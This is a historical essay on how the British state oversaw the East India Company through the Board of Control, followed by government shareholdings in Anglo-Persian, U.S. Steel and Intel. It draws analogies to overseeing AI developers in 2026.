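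The National Archives notes that the Board drafted most secret despatches from 1784, while the Company's staff drafted the other kinds. So the government usually wrote the orders on the questions most likely to involve Britain in a war, and the Company delivered them. But Philips found that the committee also often drafted secret despatches, particularly on commercial subjects, and sometimes protested strongly against the Board's. If the Board would not give way, the three directors might sign "ministerially only" and record their reasons in a minute.

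Under this arrangement, ministers knew more about the Company's foreign policy than most of its directors did, whereas a company usually knows more than the state overseeing it. Shareholders knew even less than the directors. But both the Board of Control and the Secret Committee relied on letters from the Company's officials in India.

### How a letter from India got its answer

A letter from the Governor-General took about six months to reach London. It might contain hundreds of paragraphs on taxes, law courts, the army and individual officials' complaints, and the Company usually answered it paragraph by paragraph. The Chairman read the letter and put it before the directors, and clerks copied it for the Board.

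The clerks then compiled a "collection" of all the papers that bore on the reply. Chandra reports that this usually took about six months and that a collection sometimes ran to between 15,000 and 20,000 handwritten pages. Dundas had insisted on these collections because he thought the Board could not revise a draft properly without full information. The Board's staff could not easily consult the originals because their office was in Westminster, far from East India House.

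The department of the Examiner of Indian Correspondence wrote the reply. In 1813 Samuel Johnson, who had been Examiner since before Pitt's Act, told a committee of shareholders that he drafted all the political despatches without specific instructions from the directors, and that the Chairman and Deputy Chairman rarely instructed him even on important points. But several chairmen claimed to have personally supervised the drafting, and another official, James Cobb, said that the chairmen generally supplied the main ideas for important despatches. If Johnson was even partly right, the directors depended on their clerks much as the Board depended on the directors.

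When the Chairman and his deputy were satisfied with the draft, they sent it unofficially to the Board with its collection, a step called the "previous communication." The Board's clerks studied the draft, and then the President (the head of the Board) or another member corrected it in red ink, sometimes striking out a whole series of paragraphs. The Board's secretary returned it with a short note that listed the altered paragraphs but gave no reasons.

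The Chairman decided which changes to accept. He could raise any he disliked with the President, whom he and his deputy usually met once a week. Clerks then wrote out a new draft, a committee of directors approved it, and the full Court of Directors considered it for a week or two. The Company formally submitted the draft only after these steps. The Board now had to decide within the legal time limit, and if it still wanted changes, it had to explain them in full. The final despatch spent another six months at sea.

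The following table combines the times that Chandra and Philips give for each stage.

| Stage | Usual time | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter travels to London | About 6 months | None |
| Company compiles the collection and writes a draft | 6 months or more | None |
| Board examines the draft informally | 3 to 4 months | None |
| Directors approve the draft | 1 to 2 weeks | None |
| Board examines the formal draft | Up to 14 days | 14 days (2 months from 1813) |
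| Reply travels to India | About 6 months | None |

A governor who asked a question therefore waited close to two years for the answer, even if everyone in London agreed. Disagreement there could add up to a year, and in rare cases more. By the time the answer arrived, he had often had to act on his own judgement. In 1829 the Chairman and Deputy Chairman called the system "a Government of checks" and accepted that checks always cause delay.

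The Company also had more paperwork than it could handle, and by 1807 it was two years behind with its replies. Chandra counts 9,094 folio volumes of despatches from India between 1793 and 1813, or more than eight a week, and 2,986 letters between the directors and the Board about particular points in the drafts. The number of volumes is hard to reconcile with Philips's figure of 11,218 folio pages for all the despatches that the Company sent and received in 1812, but Chandra's volumes probably include the records that came with the letters.

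### How the decision moved outside the time limit

Parliament presumably chose 14 days so that the Board could not hold up the Company's business, but the period was too short. The directors often sent several long drafts together, and the Board's members were politicians with other urgent work. Any change needed a formal letter of explanation signed by three members. A member who wanted to check a draft against a 15,000-page collection would have had to read more than 1,000 pages a day.

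The informal stage solved this problem because the 14 days did not begin until the Company formally submitted a draft. The Board could keep a previous communication for months, so its staff already knew the contents when the formal draft arrived. In 1813 Parliament extended the limit to two months, but a thorough reader would still have had to read about 250 pages a day. By then both sides found the informal exchange so useful that they kept it until the Board was abolished in 1858.

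George Canning, who became President of the Board in 1816, valued the practice for other reasons. He said its purpose was free discussion. The Board could make objections and suggest additions "without assuming the air of dictation," and each side could learn the other's opinion before committing itself publicly. Directors could give up a paragraph in private without admitting defeat, and the Board could drop a bad suggestion without embarrassment. By the time the Company submitted the official draft, it knew roughly what the Board would accept, so an open clash was much less likely.

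These advantages help explain how two bodies with overlapping powers worked together for so long. But they now made most decisions at a stage the Act did not mention. In 1813 the directors insisted that previous communications were purely informal and that both sides frequently made further changes afterwards. Chandra checked this claim against the drafts and rejected it, because the Board had returned many of the official drafts unchanged and made only trivial changes to some others.

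Foster cites figures that the Company's Secretary gave a parliamentary committee in 1852. The Board returned more than half of the previous communications unaltered, and many of its changes to the rest affected little more than the wording. It altered no more than 5 per cent of the formal drafts. Someone who looked only at the formal stage would conclude that the Board approved almost everything and miss most of its influence.

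It is still unclear how much influence the Board had at the informal stage. Chandra found that red ink covered the drafts from the Board's first four or five years, but that later drafts had very few corrections. The Company may have learned what the Board wanted, the two may have agreed, or the Board may have lacked the knowledge to object. The last explanation seems unlikely, since Foster says the Board's officials soon became fairly familiar with Indian problems. But they also had less time for each draft, as correspondence doubled between 1812 and 1830 while the number of Board clerks grew only from 23 in 1803 to 31 in 1833.

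Historians cannot settle the question, because most of the previous communications no longer exist. Foster believes that officials destroyed them in 1867 during an office move. Nobody kept minutes of the weekly meetings between the President and the chairmen. The formal papers survive in The National Archives' series *Draft Despatches submitted to the Board*, which includes the Board's amendments and its letters to the directors. Pitt's Act required the Board to give written reasons for its changes, but the informal procedure let it make most of them without giving any.

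A fixed deadline for reviewing AI models could have a similar effect. If officials had 14 days to assess a model, they and the developer would have reason to settle difficult questions before the developer formally applied. A legislature that wanted a record of those discussions would have to require one.

### What the Board knew about India

The Board's first members were Pitt, Dundas, Lord Sydney, Lord Walsingham, William Grenville and Lord Mulgrave. None of them had first-hand knowledge of Indian administration, though Dundas had studied the subject as chairman of a parliamentary committee on the causes of a war in southern India. He did most of the Board's work and chaired 33 of its 34 meetings in the first half of 1785. Chandra and Foster both point out that British ministers rarely have technical knowledge of their departments, and that the Company's directors could supply it. This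 defence is weaker for the Board than for an ordinary department, because the Board was supposed to control the directors it relied on for knowledge.

At the start, the Board had one expert, its Chief Secretary, Charles William Boughton Rouse, who had worked for the Company in Bengal for years and knew its tax system well. The rest of the staff were an under-secretary, three clerks, two solicitors, two messengers, an office-keeper and a cleaner. East India House had about 150 regular officers at the time. The Company later recruited very able writers, including the historian James Mill in 1819 and his son John Stuart Mill in 1823. Philips thinks the Company usually made the stronger case in its written arguments with the Board.

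The Board had a legal right to every document, but it did not know which ones were missing when it altered a despatch in 1787. The directors had refused certain allowances to Lieutenant-Colonel Geils, a Company officer, and the Board changed the text to grant them. When the directors objected and sent more information, the Board restored the original text. It complained that the new papers put Geils's claims in a very different light, and told the directors to send "a more perfect collection" in future.

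Later Boards included some men who had governed in India. Lord Teignmouth, a former Governor-General, was a member from 1807 to 1828, and the Earl of Buckinghamshire, President from 1812 to 1816, had been Governor of Madras. In 1832 a parliamentary committee considered whether the Board should always include someone who had served in India. The Board's Assistant Secretary argued against requiring this by law, recalling that an early secretary with Indian experience, evidently Rouse, had annoyed the President by pressing his opinions.

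The Board also got information from the private letters that governors wrote to its President. Dundas encouraged Lord Cornwallis, who became Governor-General in 1786, to write to him about matters he left out of his public letters. The Board seems to have disapproved when governors wrote privately to the Company's Chairman about public business. These letters let the Board hear from India without going through East India House. They were less useful for checking on the governors, because the governors were describing their own conduct.

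At first the public paid for the Board, and its members received no salary. The *East India Company Act 1793* required the Company to pay the Board's costs every quarter as part of its commercial expenses, up to £5,000 a year for members' salaries and £11,000 for everything else. The Board settled the amount and its President certified it, so the directors could not punish the Board by withholding money. But the legal limit made it hard to hire more staff as the work increased. Parliament raised the total to £22,000 in 1811 and £26,000 in 1813, but in 1822 the Board still had to suspend pay rises and temporarily cut salaries.

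Dundas became the Board's first paid President, with a salary of £2,000 a year from the Company's funds. When he retired in 1801, the Company gave him a pension of the same amount, which Foster describes as a sign of gratitude for his help in prolonging the Company's monopoly.

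## Where control of the East India Company failed, and the case made for it

The Board of Control's mistake over Lieutenant-Colonel Geils's allowances in 1787 was minor, but Chandra thinks incomplete files caused several of the Board's early conflicts with the directors. The Board learned of the gap in Geils's file only because the missing papers helped the directors' case. The directors would have had no reason to send papers that counted against something they wanted approved.

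### The quarrel over the King's regiments

Pitt's Act gave the Board power to "superintend, direct, and control" the government and revenues of British India, but the Board and the Company soon disagreed about what that covered. In October 1787, when France seemed a threat, Henry Dundas told the Company's chairmen that the King would raise four regiments for India. The directors accepted, then had second thoughts. The Company had its own army in India, and a King's officer took precedence over a Company officer of the same grade. Dundas offered places in the new regiments to 78 of the Company's more than 1,800 officers, but most of the others could expect to serve under newcomers. By then the danger from France had passed, and the directors said they could raise troops more cheaply themselves.

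An Act of 1781 required the Company to pay for royal regiments it had asked for. In February 1788 the directors withdrew their consent and told ministers they would carry the soldiers on the Company's ships but not pay for them. The Board replied that its general powers allowed it to send any troops it thought necessary and charge the Company. John Mansfield, one of the Company's lawyers, found the wording of Pitt's Act so broad that he could hardly say what it left out, though he still thought the Board could not make the Company pay. The shareholders split evenly on whether to support the directors, who won when the tie was broken by drawing lots.

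Pitt ended the dispute with a bill declaring that the Board already had the power it claimed. Opponents objected that Parliament was doing a court's work, and that ministers had avoided the courts because they could not influence them. Chandra finds these arguments stronger than the government's. After winning an early vote by only 57, Pitt added limits to the bill. The resulting Declaratory Act of 1788 capped the number of royal troops that the Board could charge to India at 8,045. It also stopped the Board from raising salaries unless the directors proposed the increase, and required the Company to give Parliament accounts every year. The Company's officers got equal rank with the King's.

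The broad wording of the 1784 Act meant that Parliament did not have to foresee every case, but it left the Company unable to tell what it had agreed to. When the Company and ministers disagreed, ministers had the advantage because they held a majority in Parliament, which could rewrite the law.

### Nine years over a rice bill

Major Thomas Hart was the Commissary-General, in charge of supplies, when the Company's army besieged Seringapatam in southern India in 1799. He supplied the army with his own rice, and the directors and the Board later disagreed about how much the Company owed him. The Board thought the directors had wrongly assumed that the Company's bullocks had carried the rice. It rewrote their despatch to order a more generous payment, and the directors refused to send it.

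Their lawyers argued that Hart was a merchant with an unpaid bill, which a court should settle. Robert Dundas, Henry's son and by then President of the Board, feared that if the directors could call any payment a debt, they could spend India's revenues as they liked. He and the chairmen met several times in 1809, and the dispute lapsed.

In 1812 a new President asked why the despatch had not been sent. The directors ignored his letter. When the Board wrote again two years later, the directors said Dundas had agreed to drop the matter. The Board answered that "no vestige can be traced" of any such understanding. Since nobody kept minutes of the President's meetings with the chairmen, neither side could prove its version.

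The Board asked the Court of King's Bench to order the directors to obey. The court held that the payment was compensation for goods and so did not break the rule against gratuities. It left the Privy Council to decide whether the despatch concerned government or revenue. Of the fifteen privy councillors who heard the Company's appeal, thirteen were ministers and six sat on the Board. They ruled against the Company in November 1815. The directors faced prison if they refused, so they sent the despatch with a written protest early in 1816, almost 17 years after Hart's rice had fed the army.

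Chandra reports that the two bodies usually settled a dispute within a year, so Hart's case was exceptional. But it shows how long a determined company could resist an overseer that had final legal authority. Even ordinary delays gave officials in India an excuse to ignore orders they disliked, because they could reply that circumstances had changed.

### Wars that London could not stop

Pitt's Act declared that wars of conquest were repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. The Bengal government needed London's consent to attack an Indian state, except in an emergency. In practice, the Governor-General decided what counted as an emergency, because nobody in London could judge in time.

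Richard Wellesley, Governor-General from 1798 to 1805, conquered more territory than any of his predecessors. He defeated Tipu Sultan of Mysore in 1799, took over the Carnatic and about half of Awadh in 1801, and went to war in 1803 with the Marathas, a group of powerful states in central and western India. Fighting against two of the Maratha rulers began in August, and both rulers had made peace by the end of December. A letter reporting the start of the war, travelling at the usual speed, would still have been at sea. By the time it arrived, London could punish Wellesley or give back what he had taken, but it could no longer prevent the war.

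Distance explains only part of this failure, because the overseers did not always want to enforce the ban. Wellesley had sat on the Board of Control before he went to India. Chandra notes that Dundas had been disappointed when an earlier Governor-General, Lord Cornwallis, made peace with Tipu in 1792 instead of destroying him. Cornwallis replaced Wellesley in 1805 and began to reverse his policy. The directors fully supported him, but the Board warned against conceding too much, in case Indian rulers took it for weakness. Ministers generally preferred to choose a governor they trusted and leave him wide discretion, which in Wellesley's case meant accepting his judgement about when to fight.

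The First Afghan War began with the opposite problem, because ministers kept the decision from people who might have improved it. In 1838 the Governor-General, Lord Auckland, decided to invade Afghanistan and replace its ruler, Dost Mohammad, with an exiled king, Shah Shuja, because he and ministers in London feared that Russia was gaining influence in Kabul. The government's orders went through the Secret Committee, so 21 of the 24 directors had no say. Sir John Hobhouse, then President of the Board, later told a parliamentary committee that he had made the war himself, without the directors' knowledge.

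Ministers had once tried to hide the contents of despatches even from the Secret Committee. In 1802 Lord Castlereagh, as President, asked its three members to forward sealed despatches. They did so, but insisted on being able to read what they sent in future.

British and Indian troops took Kabul in 1839. An uprising forced them out in January 1842, and Afghan fighters killed or captured nearly all of the roughly 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers who retreated. Dost Mohammad returned to power the next year. Indian taxpayers paid for most of the war.

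Nobody can know whether the full Court of Directors would have stopped the invasion, but good advice was available. Mountstuart Elphinstone, a retired Company official who had led a mission to Shah Shuja in 1809, expected the army to take Kabul easily but thought it hopeless to keep Shuja on the throne. Ministers could have consulted people like him, but secrecy meant that ministers did not have to answer them. Members of Parliament were no better informed. In 1839 the government published letters from its envoy in Kabul, Alexander Burnes, after removing passages favourable to Dost Mohammad.

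### Who answered for a decision

In 1813, Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants despite the directors' fierce opposition, and the directors especially resented the rule that all orders went out in their names. The Board replaced one of their despatches with its own, which celebrated the change. The directors protested that making them use such language "serves only to humiliate and degrade them."

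The rule also made it harder to hold anyone responsible. Lord Hardinge, a former Governor-General, gave evidence on this to a parliamentary committee in 1852. An official in India who resented a secret order might blame the three directors who had signed it, although ministers had written it. Ministers could also let the Company take the blame for a policy they had imposed.

Dismissing a governor raised a similar difficulty. Pitt's first draft let only the King recall a governor. The directors argued that they could not keep authority over officials they could not remove, and the Act gave that power to both. In April 1844 the directors used it against Lord Ellenborough, the Governor-General, who had annexed Sind the year before and then fought a short war against Gwalior. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, supported Ellenborough but could not legally prevent the recall.

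The recall shows that the directors still had one real sanction, which later governors had to keep in mind. But it came too late to change the policy, and Sind remained British. The directors' power of recall also left governors answering to two authorities, either of which could dismiss them for doing what the other wanted.

### Why the Board's corrections became rare

Chandra writes that the Board made heavy corrections in its first four or five years and then seemed to lapse into "a state of coma," though some of his own evidence suggests it was more active than that.

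Better drafting cannot explain the early decline in corrections, because the Company improved its staff too late. According to *Mill on India* (Moir, 1990), one Examiner wrote almost all the despatches until 1804, and the directors began recruiting talented outsiders only in 1809. By then, corrections had been rare for nearly 20 years. After the Geils affair, fuller files may have prevented some mistakes, and the Board had fewer reforms left to make.

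There is better evidence that the Board and the Company settled matters informally. Chandra found one surviving series of the unofficial drafts that the Company sent to the Board in advance, covering political and foreign business from 1811 to 1816. The Board altered these drafts extensively but changed little in the formal versions, so in those years, at least, it made most of its changes before the formal stage. But the series covers only one kind of business, and the Board gave no reasons for its changes, so historians cannot easily judge how much the changes mattered.

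No such drafts survive from the 1790s, when it seems more plausible that the Board became less vigilant. Dundas became Home Secretary in 1791 and took charge of the war against France in 1794, while still running the Board. In 1807 the Board reorganised its staff to match the Company's departments, and Chandra thinks it revised drafts more intelligently afterwards. Its long fight over Hart's rice also suggests that it was attentive.

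The Board also had less need to correct despatches once it could choose the governors who received them. A governor whom ministers trusted might disregard the directors' orders. The number of corrections to formal drafts is therefore a poor measure of the state's influence. If an AI regulator gradually stopped raising objections, outsiders would have the same trouble telling whether companies had improved, the two sides were settling matters in private, or the regulator had stopped looking closely.

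### Curzon's criticism and Mill's defence

Lord Curzon was viceroy of India from 1899 to 1905 and later wrote a history of British government there. He thought a committee of lunatics could hardly have devised a system "more extravagant in its madness, or more mischievous in its operation." The directors appeared to govern India, but ministers could overrule them on almost everything except trade. The Hart case and Ellenborough's recall support his criticism.

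The directors and the Board worked together better than Curzon's description suggests. Chandra considers their relations cordial on the whole and finds few serious disputes in a very large number of despatches. The directors wrote in 1813 that the Board could have made their work very difficult if it had used its great powers harshly.

Curzon also saw the value of a second informed opinion when he governed India himself. He resigned in 1905 after losing a fight to keep a separate military adviser on his council alongside the commander-in-chief, Lord Kitchener. Kitchener had attacked the arrangement as dual control.

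John Stuart Mill joined the Examiner's office of the East India Company at 17, under his father, and for many years drafted the Company's despatches about the Indian states. He became Examiner in 1856. When the government moved to abolish the Company's rule, he drafted the Company's petition to Parliament against the change.

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, argued that ministers who answer to British voters are badly placed to govern a distant country that the voters know little about. Few ministers stay in office long enough to learn the subject. He preferred to leave the work to a permanent body of people who knew the country, while ministers kept the right to inspect and veto its decisions. He thought the Company had been such a body and that Britain had been short-sighted to abolish it.

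Mill had an interest in defending his employer, but his argument does not depend on his motives. Curzon was mainly concerned with who answers for a decision, and Mill with whether the people making it know enough. An arrangement can do well on one test and badly on the other. Mill's argument is weakest in dealing with the informed body's own interests. The directors knew a great deal about India, but they also gave out valuable jobs there and answered to shareholders who wanted dividends. They resisted the King's regiments partly to protect their own officers and their control of appointments.

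Curzon and Mill both took British rule for granted. Curzon said in 1901 that Britain would be the greatest power in the world as long as it ruled India. Mill gave Hindus as an example of people fit only for limited freedom, claiming that they would lie in court to protect a man who had robbed them. Neither asked how Indians saw the system, though they had no vote for either overseer.

In 1787 the Board learned that artisans who took an advance from the Company could not do other work until they delivered the goods. It told the Bengal government to look for a remedy but gave no definite order. The artisans had no formal way to make the directors or the Board act.

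### The abolition of 1858

Parliament had been moving power from the Company to ministers for decades. It renewed the Company's privileges for about 20 years at a time and could change the terms at each renewal. In 1793 and 1813 it gave the Board more control over pensions, appointments and troops. The Company lost its monopoly of Indian trade in 1813, and an Act of 1833 ended its commercial business. After that it only governed, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend from Indian revenues.

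In May 1857 soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the rebellion spread across much of northern India. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, argued that the ministers who controlled Indian policy should answer for it openly to Parliament. His government fell before it could pass its India bill, but the next government passed the Government of India Act 1858, which transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown.

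The Act made one minister, the Secretary of State for India, responsible for all Indian affairs and gave him a council of fifteen, most of whom had to have lived or served in India for at least ten years. He could overrule the council on most matters, but he needed the approval of a majority of its members to spend Indian revenue. Parliament had accepted Mill's case for informed advisers, as well as the point Curzon later made that somebody must clearly be in charge.

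Abolition also let ministers blame the Company for policies they had helped make. Ministers had controlled its foreign policy since 1784, and the British cabinet had approved the 1856 annexation of Awadh, one of the main grievances behind the rebellion. The change of ownership didn't give London much better information either, since the Secretary of State still depended on reports from officials in India. The telegraph cable that reached Bombay in 1870 probably did more to strengthen London's control, because it cut message times from weeks to hours.

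### The comparison with technology companies in 2026

The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, argued in 2026 that its history shows why large technology companies should be curbed. In his essay, reprinted as DT Next's *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*, he writes that around 40 per cent of British MPs held the Company's shares and that its army had about 200,000 men by 1803. He compares this to technology companies' political spending and growing military role. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk declined to provide satellite coverage near Crimea, which reportedly stopped a Ukrainian drone operation. Dalrymple believes that governments can still control such companies but lack "the political nerve" to try, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*.

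The Company's history supports only part of this argument. Dalrymple dates its conquest of India from 1756 to 1803 and describes it as the work of a private company. But ministers had the final say over war and peace for the last 19 of those years, and they chose Wellesley, so the conquests continued under state control. Abolishing the Company solved a problem for the British state but did little for the people the Company had ruled. Dalrymple himself writes that Britain went on exploiting India's economy much as before once the Crown had taken over.

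Dalrymple also gives a recent example in which the government was less cautious than the company. According to DT Next, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. The company refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the president then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Dalrymple contrasts this with 1773, when Parliament intervened to restrain a company's violence. A government that gains control of an AI developer may use that control to remove safeguards as well as to add them.

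The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) uses the same history to argue against government shares in chip and AI companies. The institute, a free-market research group in Washington, thinks a state with a financial interest in a company cannot regulate it impartially. Officials may favour the company over its rivals, and managers will try to please a shareholder who is also their regulator. Its example is from 1773, when Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and then helped it sell its unsold tea in America, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

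That is a fair criticism of the state's dealings with the Company before Pitt's Act. But the British state had a financial interest in the Company without owning shares, because it demanded annual payments and wanted its loan repaid. A modern government could become just as dependent on an AI company through taxes, contracts or military needs. Barring the government from owning shares would remove one conflict of interest but leave these others. It would also not address the Board of Control's main difficulty after 1784, which was that it had to judge decisions from papers the Company had selected.

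AI developers resemble the Company most closely in this control over information. They can also act faster than an overseer can respond, as Wellesley did. If a government approves a model that later does harm, the developer and the officials can blame each other. Ministers who fear a foreign rival may keep important decisions secret, as they did before the Afghan war.

The differences between the Company and AI developers affect which remedies would work. The Company was a monopoly that needed Parliament to renew its privileges, so the state had regular opportunities to investigate it and change the terms. AI developers compete and need no such renewal. But distance is no longer a serious obstacle, since an inspector could work inside a developer's offices and read its records the same day.

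A complete file is harder to obtain from an AI developer, however, because the developer may not yet have discovered how its own model behaves. The missing papers about Geils already existed in the Company's offices.

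## Government vetoes held through shares, and the proposals for AI companies

A government can obtain a veto over a company by becoming a shareholder, whereas the Board of Control got its powers from an Act of Parliament and owned no part of the East India Company. The government may buy enough shares to appoint directors, or it may take a golden share, which lets its holder veto specified decisions regardless of the share's value. In 2026 American politicians and AI executives proposed that the US government own part of the leading AI developers. Shares can give a government income, the power to block decisions, and information about the company, but it may get one without the others.

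### Anglo-Persian: a majority stake and two directors

Before the First World War, the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil, and Britain had almost no oil of its own. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, had found oil in Persia (now Iran) in 1908 but was short of money. The Admiralty, the department in charge of the navy, sent Admiral Sir Edmond Slade and a group of experts to inspect the oilfields. They reported favourably, and the government and the company signed an agreement on 20 May 1914.

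The government agreed to put in £2.2 million, nearly all of it for ordinary shares, and Parliament approved the purchase in July. Encyclopaedia Iranica puts the government's stake at 53 per cent, while the Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran* puts it at 51 per cent. In return, the Admiralty got a guaranteed supply of fuel oil, according to Henry's *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion* (2021). The Spectator (1914) reported that ministers kept the price of the oil secret.

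The government also appointed two directors, either of whom could veto any resolution of the board or its committees. In a letter to the company on the day of the agreement, the Treasury promised to use the veto only on matters of general policy, such as:

- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the business or a change in its status
- new exploitation and the sites of wells
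- sales of oil to foreigners, or long contracts that might endanger the Admiralty's supply.

The Treasury refused to make this promise binding. If a government director used the veto, the other directors could appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty. By 1918, each department nominated one of the two government directors. The company would therefore have been appealing to the departments whose representatives had overruled it, much as the East India Company's directors had to appeal to a council that included members of the Board of Control. But the appeal did ensure that the departments considered a dispute before the veto took effect.

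The public did not see the letter for 15 years. Hansard (1929), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the Prime Minister released it in 1929. Some people wanted the government to make Anglo-Persian reduce its petrol prices, and he used the letter to explain why the government would not.

Ministers appear never to have used the veto formally, so it left almost no public record of what the government wanted from the company. They may still have had influence, because the company's managers could drop a proposal if a government director objected in private.

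The two directors sat on every board committee, so they were entitled to hear about almost everything the board discussed. But the Treasury told the company that one of them would usually be enough at a committee meeting, and that sometimes neither would need to attend.

Little of what they learned reached Parliament. In 1918 an MP complained that the government had made no statement about the company's progress since 1914. Andrew Bonar Law, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, referred him to the company's annual reports and its chairman's published speeches (Hansard, 1918), which any shareholder could read.

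The government was no more forthcoming about petrol prices in 1929. It had examined a statement of costs from the oil companies and found no reason to dispute it. An MP asked how the Prime Minister had checked the figures and was told that "a perfectly competent Department" had examined them. The government had two directors on the board of one of the companies, but the Prime Minister did not say whether anyone had asked them.

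In March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry, including the company's oilfields and its refinery at Abadan. Iranians had resented the company's terms for decades. The 1901 concession promised their government 16 per cent of net profits, so its income depended on the company's accounts, which Iranian officials complained they could not check properly. By the late 1940s the British Treasury was collecting more in tax from the company than Iran received in royalties, which gave British ministers a financial reason not to press for a settlement more generous to Iran.

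The British government had little control over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. In 1946 Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, complained that the government's large shareholding gave him no power over a company whose conduct affected Britain's relations with Iran. The company's managers handled most of the negotiations themselves. In December 1950 American oil companies agreed to share profits equally with Saudi Arabia, and the British company was too slow to offer Iran the same terms.

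It is unclear how fully the government directors warned ministers about the coming crisis. One of them, Lord Alanbrooke, had headed the British Army during the war and had no background in the oil industry. Even an oil expert might not have helped much. A director could report the company's accounts and plans, but ministers needed an accurate judgement of Iranian politics, which the company's managers had also misjudged.

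The veto was also the wrong tool, because a government director could have used it to block an offer to Iran but not to force the managers to make a better one. Ministers had the same difficulty during the oil embargo of 1973, when the government still owned nearly half of BP. Prime Minister Edward Heath asked the company to give Britain priority over its other customers. Its chairman refused to do so without a written order, and Heath did not give one.

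### U.S. Steel: a golden share in the President's name

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly 15 billion dollars. The US government approved the deal on national security grounds after the companies agreed to give the government a golden share. The share carries no claim on profits. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global called it "the hook to get the director", because it lets the government appoint one board member.

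Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, published a list of decisions that would need the President's consent. According to Fortune (2025), U.S. Steel cannot do any of the following without it:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- change its name
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- close factories
- reincorporate the business overseas.

Lutnick's list also covered any cut or delay to the investment that Nippon Steel had promised.

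The power to consent belongs to Donald Trump by name. Spotlight PA (2025) quotes the company's filings, which require the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is in office. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but that is hard to reconcile with the filings' wording.

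In November 2025, President Trump chose two Commerce Department officials to act for him (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). William Kimmitt, an under secretary, received the power to give or refuse consent. David Shapiro, the chief lawyer of the department's investment office, became the government's director. Both keep these roles only while they work for the government, unless the President decides otherwise.

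The government had already used the share by then. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that from November it would stop sending their plant steel slabs to process. It planned to keep paying about 800 employees so it could argue that it was not closing the plant. According to press reports at the time, Lutnick told the chief executive that the President would use the golden share to block the move. The company reversed its decision within days, and the President never had to formally refuse consent.

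The threat worked quickly, but it did not depend on inside information. The government seems to have heard about the plan after U.S. Steel told its workers, and Trump did not appoint Shapiro until two months later. Most decisions on the consent list would also be hard to hide. A company cannot change its name in secret, and a factory closure affects hundreds of people who have reason to complain.

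Internal use of a new AI model is much easier to hide. If a golden share required the government's consent for such use, the government would depend on the company to ask for it. The charter would also have to define internal use, and a developer could try to stay just outside the definition, as U.S. Steel apparently did by keeping idle workers on the payroll.

### Intel: a large stake without a seat

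In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the American stock market regulator, sets out the terms. The government would pay Intel about 8.9 billion dollars and receive up to 433 million shares. Of this, 5.7 billion dollars came from grants that Intel was already due to receive under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidised chip factories. The other 3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the government.

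Intel's press release described the stake as passive. The government got no seat on the board and no "governance or information rights", in Intel's words. It must vote for the board's candidates and proposals and against any that the board opposes. It may vote as it likes in three cases:

- the vote concerns an action that would break the agreement
- the vote could end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government
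- the vote could seriously impair Intel's ability to carry out the agreement.

A shareholder that always supports the board still affects the result. If every share is voted, opponents of the board need about 55.5 per cent of the other shares to win, instead of just over half. Intel warned its investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors, that the government's interests might differ from theirs, and that the government had substantial power over the laws and regulations affecting the company.

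The government can influence whether Intel sells control of its foundry business, the part that makes chips, without voting its shares. It received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at 20 dollars each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of that business. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the government's holding was worth about 41 billion dollars in October 2026, or roughly 95 dollars a share. At that price, the government could pay 4.8 billion dollars for new shares worth about 23 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the cost. Intel's directors would have to consider that cost before selling control of the business.

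The stake may even have reduced what the government knows about Intel. Intel's earlier grant contract tied payments to progress on its factories, so officials had to check it before they paid. The new agreement speeds up the payments and releases Intel from most of its obligations under that contract. As a shareholder, the government has no contractual right to information in exchange.

Documents unsealed in a shareholder's lawsuit in December 2026 give better evidence about whether such a stake can be passive. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes papers prepared for Intel's board before it accepted the deal. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." The finance chief was also told that refusing would have consequences, and that the board should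 consider how a friendly administration could help Intel, including with customers.

These papers give Intel's account of the conversations, and the full minutes remain sealed. But they suggest that the government had great influence over Intel before it owned any shares. It controlled grants that Intel needed, and Trump had called for the chief executive's resignation days before he announced the deal. The voting terms did not limit any of those powers. They also left the government with fewer ways to learn about Intel than an ordinary shareholder had, since the public learned of the board's papers through a private investor's lawsuit.

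### The President's statements and OpenAI's offer

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Later that month he argued that this would make Americans rich, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). His officials differed on how to use the shares. Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them towards Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, according to Fortune (2026).

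The White House gave no indication of how it would use its votes. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that as of July the White House had published no details. Trump argued for the stakes on financial grounds, and he did not publicly ask for board seats or access to the companies' records.

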